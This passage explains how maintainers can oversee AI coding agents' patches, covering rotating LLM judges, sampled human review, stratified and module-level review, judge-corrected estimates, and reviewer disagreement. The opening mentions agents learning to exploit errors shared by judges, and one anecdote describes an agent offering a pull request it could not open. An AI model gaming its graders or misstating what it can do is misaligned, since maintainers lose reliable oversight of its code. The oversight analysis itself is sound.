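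Changing the judge helps when each judge has its own weaknesses, because a trick that works on one may fail on the next. Cost limits how often a team can use a strong judge. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one that supplied the reward, so they used it only once every 20 steps. But judges can share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge made about seven times as many errors as their strong one, but the two made almost the same mix of errors. An agent that learned to exploit a shared error could keep doing so after the judge changed.

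## Human review by sampling

People who know a project can judge its code without a rubric, but they cannot read everything agents write. Suppose agents submit 400 patches a week to the bill-sharing application, and its maintainers have 20 hours for review. They could spend three minutes on every patch, or pick 30 patches and spend 40 minutes on each. The choice depends on what people notice when they read code closely, and on how much the maintainers can infer from 30 patches about the other 370.

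### What reviewers find

Most problems reviewers find concern maintainability. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at an engineering software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' did not affect the program's visible behavior. The programmers had lightly tested the code before review, which probably removed some functional faults.

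Over half of the company's maintainability findings concerned code structure, and about a third concerned documentation, including names. Some structural findings called for a different solution, such as using existing functionality instead of writing it again. Mäntylä and Lassenius think spotting such problems takes good knowledge of the development environment. The company's reviewers also noticed more often than the students did that code belonged in another part of the program.

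Programmers may ignore reviewers' comments, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, studied the changes made to code during review. They classified more than 1,400 changes in two projects, one written in Java and the other mostly in C. In their three samples, 69% to 81% of the changes concerned maintainability. The projects discarded 7% to 35% of review comments. Of the more than 30 projects Beller and colleagues considered that claimed to review their code, only these two reviewed every change, so the results come from unusually disciplined teams.

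These percentages give every finding equal weight, so a misspelt comment counts as much as a badly divided module. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* and found few about large design questions. Code improvements such as better readability made up 29% of the comments, and defects only 14%. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic errors, mostly simple ones, and six concerned high-level issues.

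Developers interviewed by Bacchelli and Bird said the hardest part of a review was understanding the change and the reason for it. In a survey of 873 programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Reviewing a sample is therefore much less useful if the project assigns it to whoever is free, regardless of whether they know the files.

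Reviewers also learn from what they read. One tester at Microsoft noticed a new feature during a review and realised he could use it in his own work. In Naur's terms, reading patches helps a team keep its theory of the program, and it loses some of that benefit if it reads only 30 of 400.

### Large patches and tired reviewers

Reviewers pay less attention to each file as a patch grows. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that each additional file lowered the odds of a given file receiving any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. The paper also cites an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file listed than in the last.

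Comments are an imperfect sign of careful review, though. In the same pull requests, files with more comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult files. Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes, and very small and very large ones had higher rates. Later bug fixes are a crude measure, since even among files listed first, 56.7% later appeared in one.

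Other research mostly favours small patches. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a study in which larger patches did worse on all its measures of effective review. In another survey, one developer put his limit at 50 changed lines. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) reports that reviewers in the Chromium OS project were more likely to miss a security defect if the change touched several directories, and more likely to find it the longer the review lasted. Finding a defect can prolong a review, but the result gives some support to reading 30 patches properly instead of skimming 400.

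### How people review agents' pull requests

In many projects, most agent-written code already gets no human comment. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within repositories that had both. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

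| Comments on the pull request | All agents' pull requests | Agents' pull requests in shared repositories | People's pull requests in shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| From AI tools only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| From at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people commented on about the same share of agents' and people's pull requests. But 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's work. Some of the remaining comments were short remarks such as "done" and "thanks", so the share of pull requests with a human assessment is lower than the last row suggests.

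The figures probably miss some reviews as well, including those by people who read a patch and merged it without commenting. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), which uses the same dataset, lists 39,122 general comments separately from formal reviews and comments on particular lines. Duma and colleagues' total is also 39,122, so they may have counted only the general comments. When all three kinds are counted and automated ones are excluded, 7,408 of the agents' pull requests (22%) received feedback.

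*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 projects. Conversations that a human reviewer started averaged 11.8% more comments when an agent had written the code than when a person had. In one case, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, and the reviewer learned that it could not do so only after asking where the pull request was. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing agent-written code, and counting comments does not measure the time people spend reading.

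Requests for clarification made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agent-written code, compared with 31% on human-written code. Agents may explain their changes better in the pull request, or reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it did something. The second possibility would be worrying, because Microsoft's developers found that understanding the reason for a change was the hardest part of reviewing it.

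*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about what makes agents' pull requests worth reviewing. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work, which the paper calls "reviewability debt". Respondents did not reject code just because an AI had written it. These are stated preferences, and people may act differently when they have a long queue of pull requests to review.

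### What 30 patches can show

Reviewers can draw conclusions about the patches nobody reads only if the ones they review were chosen at random. A program can draw 30 this way once the agents have finished, so that neither the agents nor the maintainers can influence the choice.

Suppose 20 of the week's 400 patches are seriously flawed, and reviewers recognise every flawed patch they read. The first patch drawn is sound with probability 380/400, the next with probability 379/399, and so on through all 30:

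```
P(no flawed patch) = 380/400 × 379/399 × … × 351/371 ≈ 0.20
```

About one week in five, the maintainers would find nothing wrong even though 5% of the patches had serious flaws.

A clean sample still rules out very high flaw rates. If a share p of the agents' patches is flawed, the chance that 30 random ones are all sound is about (1 − p)³⁰. It falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so after a clean sample of 30 the maintainers can put a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the flaw rate. For a clean sample of n patches, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

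| Patches reviewed | Chance of finding none of the 20 flawed patches | Upper bound if reviewers find none | Flawed patches nobody reads, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 9.5% | 18.5 |
| 60 | 4% | 4.9% | 17 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 15 |
| 200 | Almost zero | 1.5% | 10 |

The last column shows the difference between estimating a flaw rate and catching flawed patches. A sample of 100 estimates the rate fairly well but leaves three quarters of the flawed patches unread. The maintainers would have to review 380 of the 400 patches to have a 95% chance of reading one particular flawed patch.

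The estimate becomes more precise as weeks accumulate. After ten weeks, the maintainers would have reviewed 300 patches. If the true rate stayed at 5%, they would expect to find about 15 flawed patches, and the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether a rate of 5% has risen to 15%, for example. But if the project switched to a new model in week six, the combined figure would not describe either model well.

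A random sample of patches is useful for decisions about the agents as a whole, such as whether to rewrite their instructions or let them merge fewer patches without review. It gives little protection against a single patch that could do serious damage.

### Reviewing risky patches more often

Maintainers can catch more flaws by concentrating on patches that are likely to have them. In stratified sampling, they divide the patches into groups and draw a separate random sample from each. Suppose 40 of the 400 patches touch stored data or functions shared by many screens, and 12 of those 40 patches are flawed. The other 360 contain the remaining eight flawed patches.

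The table compares three ways to allocate 30 reviews. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated flaw rate and the true rate of 5%.

| Reviews of high-risk patches | Reviews of other patches | Flawed patches found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate groups | 30 from all 400 | 1.5 | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 10 | 6.2 | 4.2 points |
| 8 | 22 | 2.9 | 3.1 points |

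Taking 20 reviews from the high-risk group finds four times as many flawed patches as a simple random sample, but it gives a slightly worse estimate of the overall rate. The estimate is most precise with about eight high-risk reviews and 22 low-risk ones. The low-risk group gets more reviews because it is nine times as large, and the standard formula makes each group's sample proportional to its size multiplied by how much its verdicts vary.

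However reviews are split between risk groups, the overall estimate has to weight each group by its share of all patches. Suppose high-risk patches make up 10% of all patches, and reviewers find six flaws in 20 high-risk patches and none in 10 others. The weighted estimate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0%, or 3%. The plain average is 6/30, or 20%, which makes the agents look far worse because two-thirds of the reviewed patches are high-risk.

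Even the 3% figure is unreliable, because it rests on only ten low-risk patches. None of the ten had flaws, but the upper bound on the flaw rate for that group is still about 26%, which would mean more than 90 flawed patches.

Reviewing a random sample of low-risk patches is worthwhile because a team judges risk by signs of faults it already knows about, such as changes that spread over several directories or a low score from an LLM judge. If an agent starts making a new kind of mistake in small, tidy patches, the risk rules will miss it, and only these random reviews can reveal it. The reviews also show whether the rules work. If low-risk patches are flawed as often as risky ones, the maintainers need a better way to separate them.

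### Reading whole modules and longer periods

Sampling single patches works badly for checking design coherence. Suppose that two agents each add a function for reading amounts of money in the same week. Each patch looks reasonable by itself. The chance that a random sample of 30 of the week's 400 patches includes both is 30/400 × 29/399, or about 0.5%. A reviewer who gets only one of them may find the other function by searching the code, but only if its patch has been merged.

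The maintainers could instead pick a module at random and read it in its current state. For the billing module, they would ask whether each part still has a clear purpose, whether two parts do the same thing, and whether a new programmer could work out where the next change belongs. They could also read everything that agents changed in the module over a month as one large change. This would make it easy to see a series of special cases that looked harmless one at a time.

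Reviewers sometimes group related work in this way without being told to. Beller and colleagues looked at the reviews that led to the most changes and found that many had begun as separate small tasks, which developers merged during development or review. Merging made sense because one person could consider the related tasks together, but it also made the reviews longer.

Like a large patch, a large module is hard to read attentively, so the reader needs several sittings and probably a drawing of the intended design to compare with the code. If the application has 40 modules and the maintainers read two a week, they read each module about once every 20 weeks. They could more frequently read the modules that agents change most often, provided every module keeps some chance of being selected.

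Module readings should supplement the random patches rather than replace them, because patches to the same module tend to share faults. Taking m patches from each module multiplies the variance of the estimated flaw rate by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between verdicts on patches in the same module. If the maintainers review ten patches from each of three modules and r is 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 30 patches then give about as precise an estimate of the overall flaw rate as 11 drawn at random.

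Current research on automated review offers little help with this work. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 papers and found that benchmarks lack tasks about structure and other large-scale questions.

### Combining a judge with human reviewers

An LLM judge can grade all 400 patches cheaply, but it may be consistently too strict or too lenient. People can measure that error on a random sample of the patches, and the maintainers can then subtract it from the judge's result.

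Suppose the judge calls 12% of all the patches flawed. People review a random 100 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts and find that 9 are flawed, while the judge flagged 14 of the same 100. On this sample, the judge's rate was 5 points too high:

```
estimate = judge's rate on all patches − average (judge − human) difference
         = 12% − (14% − 9%)
         = 7%
```

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this method, called prediction-powered inference, is unbiased. Its estimates are right on average no matter how inaccurate the judge is, as long as people review a representative sample of the patches.

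The 7% differs from the 9% that people found because the judge flagged 14% of the sample but only 12% of all patches. The sample seems to contain slightly more than its share of bad patches, so it makes sense to lower the estimate. If the judge's verdicts were nearly random, though, that difference would mean nothing, and the correction would only add noise. A weight w fixes this by controlling how much the judge counts:

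```
estimate = 9% + w × (12% − 14%)
```

Setting w = 1 gives the 7% above, w = 0.5 gives 8%, and w = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. When the judge grades many more patches than people review, the best w is approximately the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, multiplied by the standard deviation of people's verdicts and divided by the standard deviation of the judge's.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much this helps. Let n be the number of patches that people review, N the number of others that only the judge grades, σ² the variance of the human verdicts, and ρ the correlation. With the best weight,

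```
variance of the estimate = (σ² / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))
```

If N is much larger than n, the last factor is close to 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts the variance by about a quarter, and 30 human reviews give about the same precision as 40 would without the judge. With 30 reviewed patches and 370 others, the variance falls by 23%.

The weight matters a lot with a judge like this. If the judge's verdicts have the same spread as people's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, simple subtraction gives an estimate no better than the human sample alone. With a lower correlation, the estimate is worse than that sample alone.

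Chen and colleagues also give formulas for converting a judge's accuracy into a correlation. The table applies them to a hypothetical judge at two flaw rates and to Codex's verdicts on Mathlib pull requests, where versions that were not ready to merge count as flawed.

| Judge | Share of patches flawed | Flawed patches flagged | Sound patches flagged | Correlation | Human reviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
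| Imaginary judge | 5% | 80% | 10% | 0.45 | 20% |
| Imaginary judge | 30% | 80% | 10% | 0.69 | 48% |
| Codex on Mathlib | 50% | 12% | 5% | 0.13 | 2% |

When flaws are rare, even the hypothetical judge, which seems accurate, reduces the number of human reviews by only a fifth, because most of the patches it flags have no flaws. A judge as weak as Codex was on Mathlib would hardly be worth running for this purpose.

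The same arithmetic applies when a team wants to know which of two agents writes better code. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the saving roughly equals the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and people's. If people rate one agent's patch two points above the other's on the same task, the judge's scores should differ by a similar amount. The judge can overrate both patches equally, because the excess cancels out. The researchers confirmed the method's value on six machine translation datasets, so its performance on code is less certain.

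These results assume that the team knows the best weight, but in practice the team has to estimate it from the human reviews. A sample of 30 patches containing one or two flaws is too small for that, so it would be safer to set the weight using data from earlier weeks. The usual formulas for the margin of error are also unreliable with so few flaws.

The maintainers can combine the judge with stratified sampling by reviewing more of the kinds of patch on which the judge and people disagree most often. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) divides human work according to this remaining error. If the judge is reliable about names but poor at noticing duplicated functions, patches that add functions need more human review.

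### When reviewers disagree

All of this assumes that the human verdict is correct, but METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Suppose 5% of patches are flawed, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer will reject 13.5% of all patches (4% flawed and 9.5% sound), nearly three times the true flaw rate. Reviewing more patches will not bring this figure closer to 5%. Adding a judge will not help either, because the correction pulls the judge's rate towards the reviewer's.

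If the maintainers know both of the reviewer's error rates, they can work backwards:

```
true rate = (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%
```

Mixing in patches already known to be good, as METR did, can show how often reviewers reject sound work. The formula's result is sensitive to this rate. Assuming that reviewers reject 8% of sound patches instead of 10% would change the result to 7.6%.

Disagreement between reviewers also adds random noise, which makes every estimate less precise and limits how much a judge can help. Suppose half the variation in reviewers' scores for patches comes from real differences in quality and half from personal opinion. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.7 with real quality would then correlate at only about 0.5 with one reviewer's scores. It would save a quarter of the human reviews, instead of the half it could save if reviewers always agreed.

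The usual remedy is double review, in which two people assess the same patch separately. Averaging their scores halves the variance due to opinion. But with a fixed budget of 30 reviews, double review covers only 15 patches. In the example above, the variance of the estimated average quality would be 50% higher than with 30 patches reviewed once each, so covering more patches is better for estimating an average.

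Double review is more useful for measuring how much reviewers disagree and for deciding difficult cases. The maintainers could have two people review ten randomly chosen patches from the 30 and calculate their agreement, corrected for chance. When the two differ, a third person could decide, or the team could discuss the patch and write down a rule for similar cases. Two reviewers also miss fewer faults. If each independently catches 70% of them, together they catch 91%, though in practice they will tend to miss the same subtle ones.

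Teams can reduce disagreement over time. In one project that Beller and colleagues studied, the choice of reviewer did not significantly affect how many changes followed a review. Some of the project's developers had worked together for more than eight years, and one said the review process had created a common understanding of how to write code.

How much reviewers disagree also depends on what they are asked. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), an early study of combining automatic scores with human ones, found that this reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 7% to 13%, partly because the raters disagreed. When people corrected a text summary instead of rating it on a scale, their disagreement fell to a third of its previous level, measured relative to the differences between summaries. For a patch, the equivalent would be to ask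 reviewers what they would change before merging it, which would also give the maintainers something to fix.
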